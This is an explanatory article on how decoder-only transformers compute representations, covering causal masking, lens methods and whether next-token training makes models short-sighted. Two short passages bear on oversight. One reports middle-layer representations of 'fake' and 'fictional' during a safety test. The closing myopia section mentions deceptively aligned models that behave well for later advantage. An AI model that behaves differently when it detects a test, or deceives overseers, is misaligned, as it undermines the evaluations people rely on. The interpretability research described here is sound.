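# Does next-token prediction shape what a transformer's layers represent about each token?

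## How a decoder-only transformer turns a token into a prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every item that could come next. A program can produce text of any length by repeatedly picking one of these items, appending it to the passage and running the model again. Most large language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A decoder-only transformer is the variant that only continues a sequence from left to right.

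The model computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token at every stage between the input text and the output probabilities. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside such networks, spend much of their time studying these vectors. Understanding their findings requires knowing how the model computes the vectors and what it is trained to use them for.

### One sentence through the model

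A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary. Common words are usually one token, while rare words are split into fragments. In the example "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii", we assume each of the six words is one token. A token's position is its place in the sequence, so "Obama" is at position 2.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but its layout is simple and newer models keep the outline. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), gives its dimensions: a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, in the largest version, 1,600 numbers per vector. The embedding matrix is a table with one row of 1,600 numbers for each token. The model looks up the row for "Obama", and that row is the starting vector at position 2. At this point the vector holds nothing about the context. (Models also need information about word order,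 which GPT-2 adds right after the lookup.)

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in this version. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a feed-forward part (often called an MLP). Write h(i, ℓ) for the representation, or hidden state, at position i after layer ℓ, so that h(i, 0) is the embedding. In the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give it, which leaves out some rescaling steps, the update rule is:

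m(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + Attention( h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(i, ℓ−1) )

h(i, ℓ) = m(i, ℓ) + FeedForward( m(i, ℓ) )

The plus signs mean that each part adds to the vector instead of replacing it. The last representation is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added at that position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers communicate only through it. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

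Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position i, a head multiplies the current vector by one learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vector at each position j by another to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their dimension, gives a score for each j. The head turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then takes a weighted sum of what it extracts from the vector at each j and adds the result to the residual stream at i. A rule called the causal mask restricts the sum to j ≤ i. In the example, a head at position 5 ("in") that puts most of its weight on position 2 would bring information about Obama into the vector for "in".

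The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it several times longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to its original length. Barez and colleagues write that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward parts often transform features and retrieve facts. So one would expect attention to carry "Obama" over to position 5 and some feed-forward part, there or earlier, to supply the birthplace.

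The unembedding matrix follows the last layer and also has one vector per token of the vocabulary. The dot product of the final representation with a token's unembedding vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If there were only three tokens, and at position 5 "Hawaii" scored 4, "Chicago" 2 and "the" 1, the exponentials would be about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

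Because the final representation is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each token's score is also a sum of contributions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits the score into one term from each attention head, one from each feed-forward part and one from the original embedding. Even after the last layer, the vector at position 5 still contains the embedding of "in", unless some layer has removed it.

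### The target is one position ahead

Training compares the prediction at each position with the token that actually follows. If x(i) is the token at position i in a text of n tokens, the next-token loss is:

L = − Σ log p( x(i+1) | x(1), …, x(i) ), summed over i from 1 to n−1

With the numbers above, the loss at position 5 is −log 0.84, or about 0.17, because the text continues with "Hawaii". If it had continued with "the", the loss would have been about 3.2. A single pass over the sentence produces five predictions, each with its own loss. The target is "Obama" at position 1, "was" at position 2, and so on up to "Hawaii" at position 5. Training adjusts all the matrices in small steps to lower the sum of these losses.

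The vector at position i starts as the embedding of token i, but by the last layer it has to encode a prediction of token i+1. Somewhere in between, the vector at position 2 has to shift from mostly representing "Obama" to predicting "was". Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, see a structural tension here, because the additive residual stream keeps carrying the current token forward while the loss depends only on how well the model predicts the next one.

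Elhage and colleagues consider the simplest case, a model with no layers that embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. The model gets no information from other positions, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. Given "Barack", it would give "Obama" a high score. The unembedding, despite its name, should therefore not simply undo the embedding, because "Barack" would be a bad prediction for the token after "Barack".

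Full-sized models contain something like this minimal model. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained models for a small set of parameters that would still make bigram predictions with the others set to zero. In Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings had token-by-token losses that correlated at 0.96 with those of a true bigram model. The rest of the network improves on these predictions, mostly by using context.

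### Tied and untied embeddings

The model uses a table with one vector per token at its input and another at its output. Some models use the same table for both, in which case the embeddings are called tied rather than untied. Press and Wolf proposed tying in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) and found that it improved prediction in an older kind of network.

In a tied model, the embedding of "Obama" and the vector used to score "Obama" as a prediction are the same 1,600 numbers. The vector at position 2 starts as an entry in the embedding table, the layers only add to it, and the model scores predictions by comparing the final vector with that same table. Tying therefore gives a definite meaning to asking, at any depth, which token the vector is closest to, where the closest token is the one whose entry has the largest dot product with the vector. This measure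 favours long vectors, so it is not quite ordinary distance. If the closest token is "Obama", the vector still resembles its input, whereas if it is "was", the vector already resembles its target. The logit lens, the first of several such reading methods, is based on this idea.

A prediction read from a middle layer may not be informative. As *interpreting GPT* points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still carry out the same computation, but reading its middle layers this way would produce gibberish. The additive design makes that less likely, because a layer can leave the vector unchanged simply by adding zero.

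Tying also increases the conflict between representing the current token and predicting the next one. In a tied model with no layers, ignoring normalisation, the score of "Obama" after "Barack" is the dot product of their embeddings. The score of "Barack" after "Obama" is the same, even though the two orders are not equally likely. Worse, an embedding tends to have a higher dot product with itself than with other embeddings, so the unchanged vector tends to predict a repeat of the current token. The layers have to change the vector to prevent this.

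An untied model has separate embedding and unembedding tables, so each token has two vectors, and these can differ completely. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compares the two vectors in several untied models and finds them largely orthogonal, meaning their directions barely overlap. The unembedding can still be applied at a middle layer to see what the model would predict from there. But if the current token does not appear in the result, that is no evidence that the layer's vector has lost it.

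Sharing one table between input and output (weight tying) saves a larger share of the parameters in a small model than in a large one. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Pythia family, the input and output tables make up 73% of the 70-million-parameter model but only 9% of the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Accordingly, Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie the tables, and those with 8 billion or more do not. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 among the tied families and DeepSeek-V3 among the untied ones. Much of the cleanest evidence from experiments on nearest tokens will therefore come from small models, which limits what these experiments can show about the largest ones.

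When a model uses one table for both input and output, Lopardo and colleagues find that the output role dominates, which suggests that next-token prediction influences even the model's input representations. They compared two training runs of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B, one with a shared (tied) table and one with separate (untied) tables. After the best linear alignment, the tied table had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output table and 0.53 with its input table (1 would be a perfect match). During the first thousand steps of a tied run, about 70% of the training signal reaching the shared table came from the output end.

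To test whether that imbalance was the cause, they multiplied the signal from the input end by five. The table moved only slightly towards the input role, and its similarity to the untied output table fell from 0.384 to 0.369. They had one run per setting, and the two OLMo models also trained on different versions of the data. Still, Press and Wolf reported the same lean towards the output in 2016, for a different architecture. In tied models, then, next-token prediction seems to shape a token's vector before it reaches the first layer.

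### Terms for what a vector contains

Researchers can look for more in a representation than its similarity to a token. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with long vectors, the embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a fairly small share of the available dimensions, leaving plenty of room for other content. Work on that content often uses four terms.

A **feature**, in the simplest sense, is a direction in the residual stream. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, define it as the dot product of the representation with some fixed vector. A large value might mean that the token is a person's name, and a small one that it is not. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the word is also used for the units of a sparse autoencoder and the nodes of a circuit. Not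 everything in a model can be described as a direction; Barez and colleagues cite a good deal of evidence for that description, but also a fair number of counterexamples.

A **linear probe** is a small linear model trained to predict a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from a token's representation. If the probe succeeds on examples outside its training data, the representation contains that information in a form that is easy to extract. Ferrando and colleagues stress that this does not show that the transformer uses the information.

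Researchers use a **sparse autoencoder** to look for features without choosing a list of properties in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each representation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which usually has many more directions than the vector has dimensions. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt vector and the total activity in the dictionary. Researchers then work out what each direction stands for from the texts that activate it.

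Activation patching tests whether a representation affects the output. A researcher runs the model on "Barack Obama was born in" and on "Angela Merkel was born in", copies the vector at position 2 from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. If the prediction shifts from Hawaii towards Hamburg, the output depends on something in that vector.

### The question

The target at position 2 is "was", which is easy to predict because a name has just ended and a verb is likely. Who Obama is hardly matters for that prediction, though it matters a great deal three positions later. The example doesn't show whether the vector at position 2 already holds facts about Obama or only what helps predict "was", because position 5 could fetch just the name and do the remaining computation there.

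Researchers often find that the vector at a position in a language model holds much more than what is relevant to the next token, including features that do not help predict it at all. Rofin and colleagues note that one could reasonably expect the vector to hold only what is relevant to the next token, and that researchers found this on certain artificial tasks.

The answer matters to anyone who wants to supervise a model by reading its internal computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) lists monitoring for signs of dangerous reasoning among the field's main goals. Reading intermediate representations adds much to reading the output only if they contain more than early drafts of the next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports finding words in the middle layers of Claude models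 that were neither the input nor the coming token, including "fake" and "fictional" during a safety test. Suppressing those representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

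## What causal masking lets one position know and pass on

The causal mask determines which tokens can affect a vector and which parts of the model can use that vector afterwards. This part of the answer follows from the architecture, and researchers on every side accept it.

### What a position can depend on

Because of the mask, h(i, k), the vector at position i after layer k, depends only on the vectors at positions 1 to i one layer below, as Barbero, Banino and colleagues point out in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024). The same rule applies at every layer down to the embeddings, so h(i, k) depends only on the tokens x(1) to x(i) and the model's weights, not on the next token, x(i+1).

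The sentences "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" and "Barack Obama met Angela Merkel" therefore give identical vectors at position 2, at every layer. If the vector there resembles "was", it is because training adjusted the weights until they computed a good guess from "Barack Obama". Training uses the mask so that the model can process all positions in parallel while each one predicts the token after it, as Lys and colleagues explain. Without the mask, position 5 could copy "Hawaii" from position 6 instead of learning to predict it.

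The same rule makes text generation affordable. Since position 2 cannot read anything after it, its vectors stay the same however long the text grows. Later positions need only two things from it at each layer: its key and its value, the usual name for what a head extracts from a position. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, give the formulas, which look like this without the step that encodes word order:

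key(i, k) = norm( h(i, k−1) ) · W_K

value(i, k) = norm( h(i, k−1) ) · W_V

The model computes each token's keys and values once and stores them in the key-value cache. When a new token arrives, the model computes one new column of vectors and adds its keys and values to the cache. Without the mask, each new token would change the earlier tokens' vectors, and the model would have to reprocess the whole text.

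Later positions can get information from position 2 only through that cache. The formulas for layer k use h(i, k−1), so in a model with L layers the cache holds keys and values made from h(2, 0) through h(2, L−1), but nothing made from the last representation, h(2, L).

### The last layer has one reader

*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) describes two uses of a representation. The model keeps processing it at its own position, and later positions can read it through attention. The balance between these uses changes with depth. Attention in layers k+1 through L can read h(i, k), so later positions have L−k chances to read it. In the 48-layer GPT-2, they have 48 chances to read an embedding, 24 to read the output of layer 24, and one to read the output of layer 47.

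Later positions can't use the output of layer 48 at position i, because no layers follow it. Only the unembedding uses that output, to predict token i+1. Anything layer 48 adds at "Obama" is therefore useless unless it helps predict "was". When the prompt already contains the token after "Obama", even that prediction isn't needed, and one could leave out everything layer 48 adds at position 2 without changing the model's answer.

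This limits what is worth adding in the last layer, but the last vector can still contain other content that earlier layers left in the residual stream.

A small grid makes the intermediate cases clear. Suppose there are four tokens and three layers. In each layer, information either stays at its position or moves to a later one through attention. Starting from the embedding at position 2, there are six routes to h(4, 3), the vector that gives the prediction at position 4:

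| Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| position 2 | position 2 | position 2 | position 4 |
| position 2 | position 2 | position 3 | position 4 |
| position 2 | position 2 | position 4 | position 4 |
| position 2 | position 3 | position 3 | position 4 |
| position 2 | position 3 | position 4 | position 4 |
| position 2 | position 4 | position 4 | position 4 |

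What layer 1 computes at position 2 can reach position 4 only by the top three routes. What layer 2 computes there can take only the direct jump in layer 3, and what layer 3 computes there cannot reach position 4 at all. In training, gradients from the loss at position 4 flow back to position 2 along the same six routes.

The grid also shows that a result can come too late for some layers to use. If layer 2 identifies a fact at position 2, layers 1 and 2 at position 4 cannot use it, because attention in each layer reads only the outputs of the layer directly below. This is true even during generation, when the model finishes position 2 before it starts position 4 and the fact is already in memory. If GPT-2 did not retrieve Obama's birthplace at position 2 until layer 40, position 5 could use it only in the last eight layers, from layer 41 onwards. The model can pass a result to lower layers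 only by writing it as text, because each word it writes becomes input to the first layer.

Position 1 has ten routes to the same prediction, position 3 has three, and position 4 has one, but a token's influence also depends on the attention along its routes. Barbero and colleagues proved an upper limit on how strongly each input token can affect the final vector. The limit is a sum over all such routes, each weighted by the attention along it, so a route with almost no attention adds almost nothing. Their proof treats the attention weights as fixed, which they are not in a real model. They use the larger number of routes from early tokens to help explain why Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, could copy the first digit of a long string more easily than the last. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits.

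### What the mask costs

In "She walked to the bank of the river", the model processes "bank" before it reaches "river". The vector at "bank" is therefore the same as in "She walked to the bank to pay in a cheque", and it doesn't change after "river" arrives. Later positions have to resolve the ambiguity. The position of "river" can read "bank" and build the right meaning in its own vector, but any later position that reads "bank" directly still gets the ambiguous vector. In encoders such as BERT, which have no causal mask, "river" can change the vector at "bank".

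In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) measured a disadvantage of this kind. They gave 21 decoder-only models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, reading-comprehension questions with four answer options. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came after them, about the same as with no passage at all. In either order, the last position can attend to both the passage and the options. But when the passage comes last, the model computes the vectors for the options without it, so the comparison between the options and the passage must happen at the very end.

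Unfamiliarity with the format does not seem to cause the gap, since it was nearly the same in base and instruction-tuned models, and five worked examples recovered only 3.1 points. The models could also repeat the options correctly, so they still had access to them. Three encoder families, including BERT, showed almost no gap (0.02 points), though they also differ from the other models in size and training.

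Ok and Lee then ran each question in both orders and copied the options' vectors in the middle-to-late layers from the run with the passage first into the run with the passage last. This recovered 6.0 of the 14.7 points. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2. When they kept the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, accuracy fell to 42.5%, well below the score with the passage last, so the block must have done some extra damage.

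The mask is clearly a large part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. The gap was 22.4 points when the right answer was option A and 9.9 when it was option D. Ok and Lee point out that D is closest to the passage. But the tokens in an option cannot attend to a passage that comes after them, whichever option it is, so the mask alone does not explain this difference.

### Repeating the text or removing the mask

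Search engines and similar tools often need an embedding, a single vector that represents the meaning of a whole text. A common method is to average the last-layer vectors at all positions. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can make sentences look more alike than they are. For example, "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings" have identical vectors for their first three words.

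Their remedy, echo embeddings, gives the model the text twice and averages only over the second copy, where every position can read the whole first copy. This raised the score of Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, from 45.9 to 55.1 on part of a standard embedding benchmark, without further training. In a separate test with made-up sentences, they averaged only over the first half of the second copy, and the result still distinguished sentences that differed only in their second halves.

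The vectors for early words contain information from later text when the mask allows it. This is a little surprising, because in a second copy of the text the model could predict nearly every next token by copying. Part of the effect may still come from ordinary next-token prediction, since at the last word of the first half the model is trained to predict the first word of the second half.

The last position can attend to the whole text, so its vector could in principle be a good embedding, but Springer and colleagues found that it scored only 32.5 in Mistral-7B. When the prompt asked the model to summarise the same text in one word, the last vector scored 55.0, almost the same as echo embeddings. The main change was that the next token now had to be a summary. The information the last layer holds about a text therefore seems to depend heavily on what the model has to predict next, although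 this method was also more sensitive to the exact wording of the prompt.

Removing the mask is the more obvious remedy. In *LLM2Vec*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) let every position in a trained model attend to every other one. Without retraining, the embedding score of Llama-3-8B fell from 44.0 to 30.6, as might be expected of a model trained without access to later words. Mistral-7B unexpectedly improved from 42.5 to 46.9. They then trained the models to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia text using the context on both sides. After 1,000 steps, which took 100 minutes on one GPU, Llama scored 48.8 and Mistral 49.4. Such short training, on text that was probably in the models' original training data, is unlikely to have added much knowledge of language, so most of what the models needed to use later words must already have been in the weights.

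The advantage of seeing later text mostly disappears when a model is fine-tuned to produce embeddings. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Mistral-7B, all using the vector at the last position as the embedding. The version with the usual causal mask scored 64.0, the one without a mask 64.2, and the one with repeated text 64.7. Training can evidently make the last position gather information that the earlier positions lack.

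Repetition also helps models answer questions. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the entire prompt for seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without step-by-step reasoning, repetition gave a significant improvement in 47 of 70 comparisons and a significant loss in none. The largest gains came on tasks they had designed to show the effect. One task listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. When the prompt appears only once, the model computes the vectors for the names without access to the question that follows them. In the second copy, those vectors can use the question from the first. Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long did not help.

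When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because reasoning often begins by restating the question, so the model makes its own second copy. It also matters which text is repeated. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets. If the passage comes before the question, repeating the question leaves the passage's vectors unchanged.

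### How much later positions use the upper layers

The mask lets later positions read an earlier position's output from every layer except the last. In 2024, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested whether they do so in models with six to seven billion parameters. They changed the vectors at all positions except the current one and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

In one test, they froze the earlier positions at layer k, so all higher layers read the same vectors. On questions about capital cities, this did no harm once k was about halfway up the 32 layers. In another test, they replaced the earlier vectors at layer k with random ones of the same length, which was harmless only when k was in about the top 30% of layers. Between these two depths, the current position apparently still reads the earlier ones but doesn't depend on anything the layers above the middle add to them.

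They also replaced the vector for "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with the vector for "France" from the same layer. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was made in roughly the first two thirds of the network, and "Rome" when it was made later. By then the information needed for the answer had already passed from "Italy" to the last position, so changing the vector at "Italy" made no difference.

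Not every task followed this pattern. In a reading-comprehension test, Mistral-7B needed the earlier positions intact up to layer 30 of 32. In simple arithmetic, random vectors were harmless only in the top 10% of layers.

Later work on newer and larger models supports the main result. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B at every position up to a random point in a maths problem, then measured the changes after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had hardly any effect on later positions, apart from a few layers near the very top. But when they skipped the same layers at every position, the model's predictions changed about as much as when they skipped earlier ones. This suggests that the upper layers are important mostly for the prediction at their own position. The main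 figures come from ten problems, though they report similar results for other Llama and Qwen models.

The causal mask probably doesn't explain why late layers have weak effects on other positions. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeats the experiment on models of protein sequences and finds the same pattern, including in ESM2, which has no causal mask and predicts hidden amino acids from both sides. In ESM2, as in a language model, other positions have few layers left in which to use a late layer's output.

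Engineers now use the pattern to save computation. He et al. skipped the last third of the layers for every prompt token except the final one, with no retraining. Average scores fell by only 0.1 to 1.7 points across three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. When they skipped those layers for the final prompt token as well, Qwen3-VL's score on questions that combine several documents fell from 63.1 to 11.5. The model has to make a prediction from that token, but it needs the others only so that later positions can attend to them. Skipping half the layers, again for every prompt token except the final one, reduced the same score to 34.7.

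The upper layers still needed keys and values from the prompt tokens. He and colleagues filled the gaps in the cache with keys and values computed from each token's last vector before it stopped, much as in the 2024 freezing test. Without these, accuracy on maths problems fell from 80% to 2%.

*Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn to work with almost no access to the prompt in its upper layers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B so that its top eight layers could access only the marker that opens every text, and not the rest of the prompt. It averaged 51.2 on 11 benchmarks, against 51.4 for an ordinarily fine-tuned model, although its score for following instructions fell by 2.2 points. Without access to the marker, the average was 49.1. The marker carries no information about the prompt, but attention weights must sum to one, and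 a head can put its weight on the marker when no other position is useful. The lack of such a position may also explain part of the collapse that He and colleagues saw.

These upper layers still need attention to the most recent text, though, even when they can do without the long prompt before it. When Oh and colleagues also stopped the generated tokens from attending to one another there, the average dropped to 47.2. *TokenGate* (2026) removes less of the prompt. Above a certain layer, the model keeps keys and values only for the prompt tokens that a learned gate selects.

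All these experiments remove or replace whole vectors. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, instead measured the effect of very small changes, as part of a study of the Jacobian lens, a method for reading intermediate vectors. Their measure, Jacobian energy, is:

E(i, j, k) = ‖ ∂h(j, L) / ∂h(i, k) ‖²

The energy for positions i and j after layer k is large if a slight change to the vector at position i after that layer would greatly change the final vector at position j. The causal mask makes it zero whenever j comes before i. After the last layer, it is also zero for every pair of different positions, because only the unembedding uses those vectors. All the energy must therefore end up on the diagonal, where i = j, but how early it gets there is an open question.

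In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the total energy falls with depth and that fewer and fewer pairs of positions account for most of it. They plotted the strongest 400 pairs in each layer, about 13% of all pairs. In later layers, these lie mostly on or near the diagonal, so a position mainly affects its own prediction and those just after it. The exceptions form lines across the plot, because a few positions influence many later ones and a few others are influenced by many earlier ones.

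This agrees with the experiments that skip or replace layers, but it is weaker evidence. The results come from unfinished work on one model, and the pattern of lines rests on inspecting a plot. The fall in total energy is also partly an effect of the measure. Csordás and colleagues found that residual stream vectors grow rapidly longer with depth, so a change of fixed size disturbs an early vector much more than a late one. This does not affect the comparison between positions within a single layer, which is where the diagonal and the few broadcasting positions appear.

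## Three accounts of what a token's representation is for

Below the last layer, the vector at a position can affect the prediction made there and many later ones. Researchers disagree about which of these uses explains what the vector contains. In this section, information in a representation is "for" a prediction if it arose in training because it lowered the loss on that prediction.

In the refinement account, each layer improves a guess at the next token. The two-jobs account adds that the token's representation must also carry information for later positions. In the middle-stage account, the newest of the three, intermediate layers represent concepts that are neither the input nor the next token, and only the last few layers prepare the output.

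### Refining a guess

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's own unembedding to its intermediate vectors and found rough guesses at the next token that improved in later layers. The post suggests, "more speculatively", that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space". In this view, GPT turns each input into a predicted output almost at once, then refines that guess using the guesses at other positions, which are changing too.

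The argument is that GPT-2 has only 48 layers to turn its vector for "Obama" into a prediction of "was". Each layer that keeps the vector close to "Obama" leaves one fewer for working out the prediction, so it helps to start early.

Weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights during training, gives a reason for the refinement to be gradual. Suppose the vector has to move a distance of 1 and, to simplify, that a layer needs weights proportional to the distance it moves the vector. If one layer moved it the whole way, the penalty would be 1² = 1. If four layers each moved it a quarter of the way, the total penalty would be 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4. Training therefore favours many small changes over one large one.

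Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give the idea a formal version. Write F(i, k) for everything layer k adds at position i, and L for the number of layers. Then for any layer k:

scores at i = Unembed( norm( h(i, k) + F(i, k+1) + … + F(i, L) ) )

Dropping the F terms leaves the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer k. Belrose and colleagues see each F as a small update to that hidden prediction, and they call the sequence of predictions from the first layer to the last the prediction trajectory.

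They also judge the trajectory by a standard from the theory of rational belief. A rational person's opinion should not drift in a foreseeable direction, because someone who foresaw the change would make it now. Suppose that, averaged over a large body of text, the middle layers gave "the" half the probability that the final layer gives it. The correction would be foreseeable, so the middle layers' output would be a poor candidate for the model's best guess so far. The logit lens often fails this test. Their tuned lens, which adds a learned map for each layer, does much better, partly because they train the maps to match the final output.

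The best support for the refinement account comes from the architecture. The final vector at a position is used only to predict the next token, and every layer adds to the residual stream that ends in this vector. Because these additions persist, the simplest thing for a layer to add is a vector that already points towards the right output.

This argument is good for the last layers but weak for the middle ones. The sum above holds for any residual network, whatever the F terms compute, so forty layers could collect facts about Obama and the last eight could turn the result into "was". Only the final layer's vector is used solely to predict the next token, since later positions can still read the vectors from earlier layers.

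Weight decay doesn't help much either, because it favours small steps without favouring any direction. This argument led nostalgebraist to expect early layers to resemble the input and late layers the output, with a gradual shift in between. The post offers no settled explanation of why the resemblance to the input mostly vanished after one layer.

Copying raises a further difficulty, which nostalgebraist also noticed. If a text contains a rare word such as "plasma" and later repeats the phrase around it, the model has to get the second "plasma" from the first. A vector that had become only a guess at the word after "plasma" would help little with this. Attention in the first layer could still read the original embedding, but attention in a layer near the top, where the model may first detect the repetition, could not.

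Perhaps the guess itself preserves the word, in the form "whatever usually comes after 'plasma'". nostalgebraist doubted this, because each layer has its own weights and would have to learn the code separately, but also granted that the vectors probably contain other information that scores over tokens do not reveal. If so, the refinement account does not cover everything in the vector.

### Two jobs for one vector

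A year earlier, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) had described what such other information might be for. The paper starts from the information bottleneck, a theory that a network learning to predict Y from X gradually compresses X to what matters for Y. The ideal intermediate representation T keeps I(T; Y) high and I(T; X) low, where I(A; B) measures how much one can learn about B from A.

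If "was" were the only target at position 2, the vector there should lose nearly everything that distinguishes Obama from Angela Merkel.

Voita and colleagues point out that a single token's vector must both predict the output and preserve information that the model needs for building other tokens' vectors. The difference between Obama and Merkel is then worth keeping at position 2, because the model will need it at position 5.

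The balance between these jobs depends on the training task. A translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, predicts nothing directly from its vectors, so they only have to supply information. A model like BERT learns to fill in hidden words, so its target at a position is the token that belongs there. A left-to-right language model has the most awkward combination. It must predict one token from a vector in which later positions may need to look up another. Voita and colleagues suspected that this made such models a worse starting point for other language tasks, because their vectors discard the current token without having access to the future. (Developers have since built most large language models this way regardless.)

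A position does not have to store all the information about the input that later layers might use. If it loses some, attention can fetch that information from another position that still has it. Later layers cannot recover information that has been lost at every position.

The two-jobs account also has a clear mechanism in training. The signal that reaches the vector at position i after layer k is a sum over the losses at that position and all later ones:

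∂(total loss)/∂h(i, k) = ∂loss(i)/∂h(i, k) + ∂loss(i+1)/∂h(i, k) + … + ∂loss(n−1)/∂h(i, k)

For "Obama" in the six-word sentence, the sum has four terms, one each from predicting "was", "born", "in" and "Hawaii". After the last layer, only the "was" term is left. Before that layer, all four can contribute, and the training procedure gives the "was" term no special weight. That term is still likely to be large, because the model predicts "was" only from position 2, whereas positions 3, 4 and 5 can each compute part of what it needs to predict "Hawaii".

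*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024) introduces names for two ways a vector can come to serve later positions. In pre-caching, the model computes features at one position that are irrelevant to the prediction there but may be useful later. Breadcrumbs are features that the model computes for the immediate prediction and that later positions happen to need too. For example, the fact that a name has just ended helps predict "was" and may also help position 5 find the name.

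If breadcrumbs were the only mechanism, each vector would contain only what predicting the next token requires, even if later positions read it constantly. That is compatible with the refinement account, but pre-caching is harder to reconcile with it. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in small models, are a likely example of pre-caching. An early head records in the vector at "Obama" that the previous token was "Barack". When "Barack" appears again, a head in a higher layer attends to the position with that record and predicts "Obama". The record does little to help predict a word like "was" right after the first "Obama", because that prediction hardly depends on the first name.

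### The debate over short-sighted models

AI safety researchers have argued about the same question under the name of myopia. A model that cared only about its next prediction would seem to have no reason to behave well now for the sake of some later advantage, as a deceptively aligned model would. Whether next-token training produces such a model is less obvious. janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, argues that "myopic" can mean three different things and that only one of them applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict existing text. (By its own note, GPT-4 wrote most of the post's text from a human's ideas.)

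A cognitively myopic model would not consider the future at all. Next-token training discourages this, because considering what might come later often helps predict the next token. Predicting a strong chess player's next move requires some thought about the opponent's replies, and choosing between "a" and "an" requires some idea of the word that will follow.

A value-myopic model would be optimised only for the accuracy of its next prediction. According to janus, transformers are not value-myopic, because gradients flow back through attention and optimise earlier computation to be useful at later positions. When the next token is easy to predict, we should expect the model to use most of its computation to prepare for later tokens.

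In janus's view, pretraining does make a model consequence-blind. The training text already exists, so a prediction at position 2 cannot change the token at position 3. The model therefore has no incentive to favor words that would make the rest of the text easier to predict. This holds only partly when the training text includes output from language models. It fails in reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, a later stage of training for most chat models, because the early words affect the later ones and the score.

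The most disputed claim in the post is that a model "can and will implicitly sacrifice next-token prediction accuracy" for accuracy on later tokens. In the comments, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger asked whether this would happen even with infinite capacity. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, replied that it would not, and that he didn't think janus was claiming it would. A model with unlimited capacity could predict both the next token and later ones as well as possible, so the conflict arises only when the same limited computation has to be used for both.

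Oesterheld's toy model shows which parts of a network face this conflict. The data are triplets (x, z₁, z₂), and the model makes its predictions in three steps:

y = f(x)

prediction of z₁ = g₁(y)

prediction of z₂ = g₂(y, z₁)

In training, g₂ receives the true z₁ rather than the model's prediction of it. The loss on z₁ adjusts f and g₁, and the loss on z₂ adjusts f and g₂.

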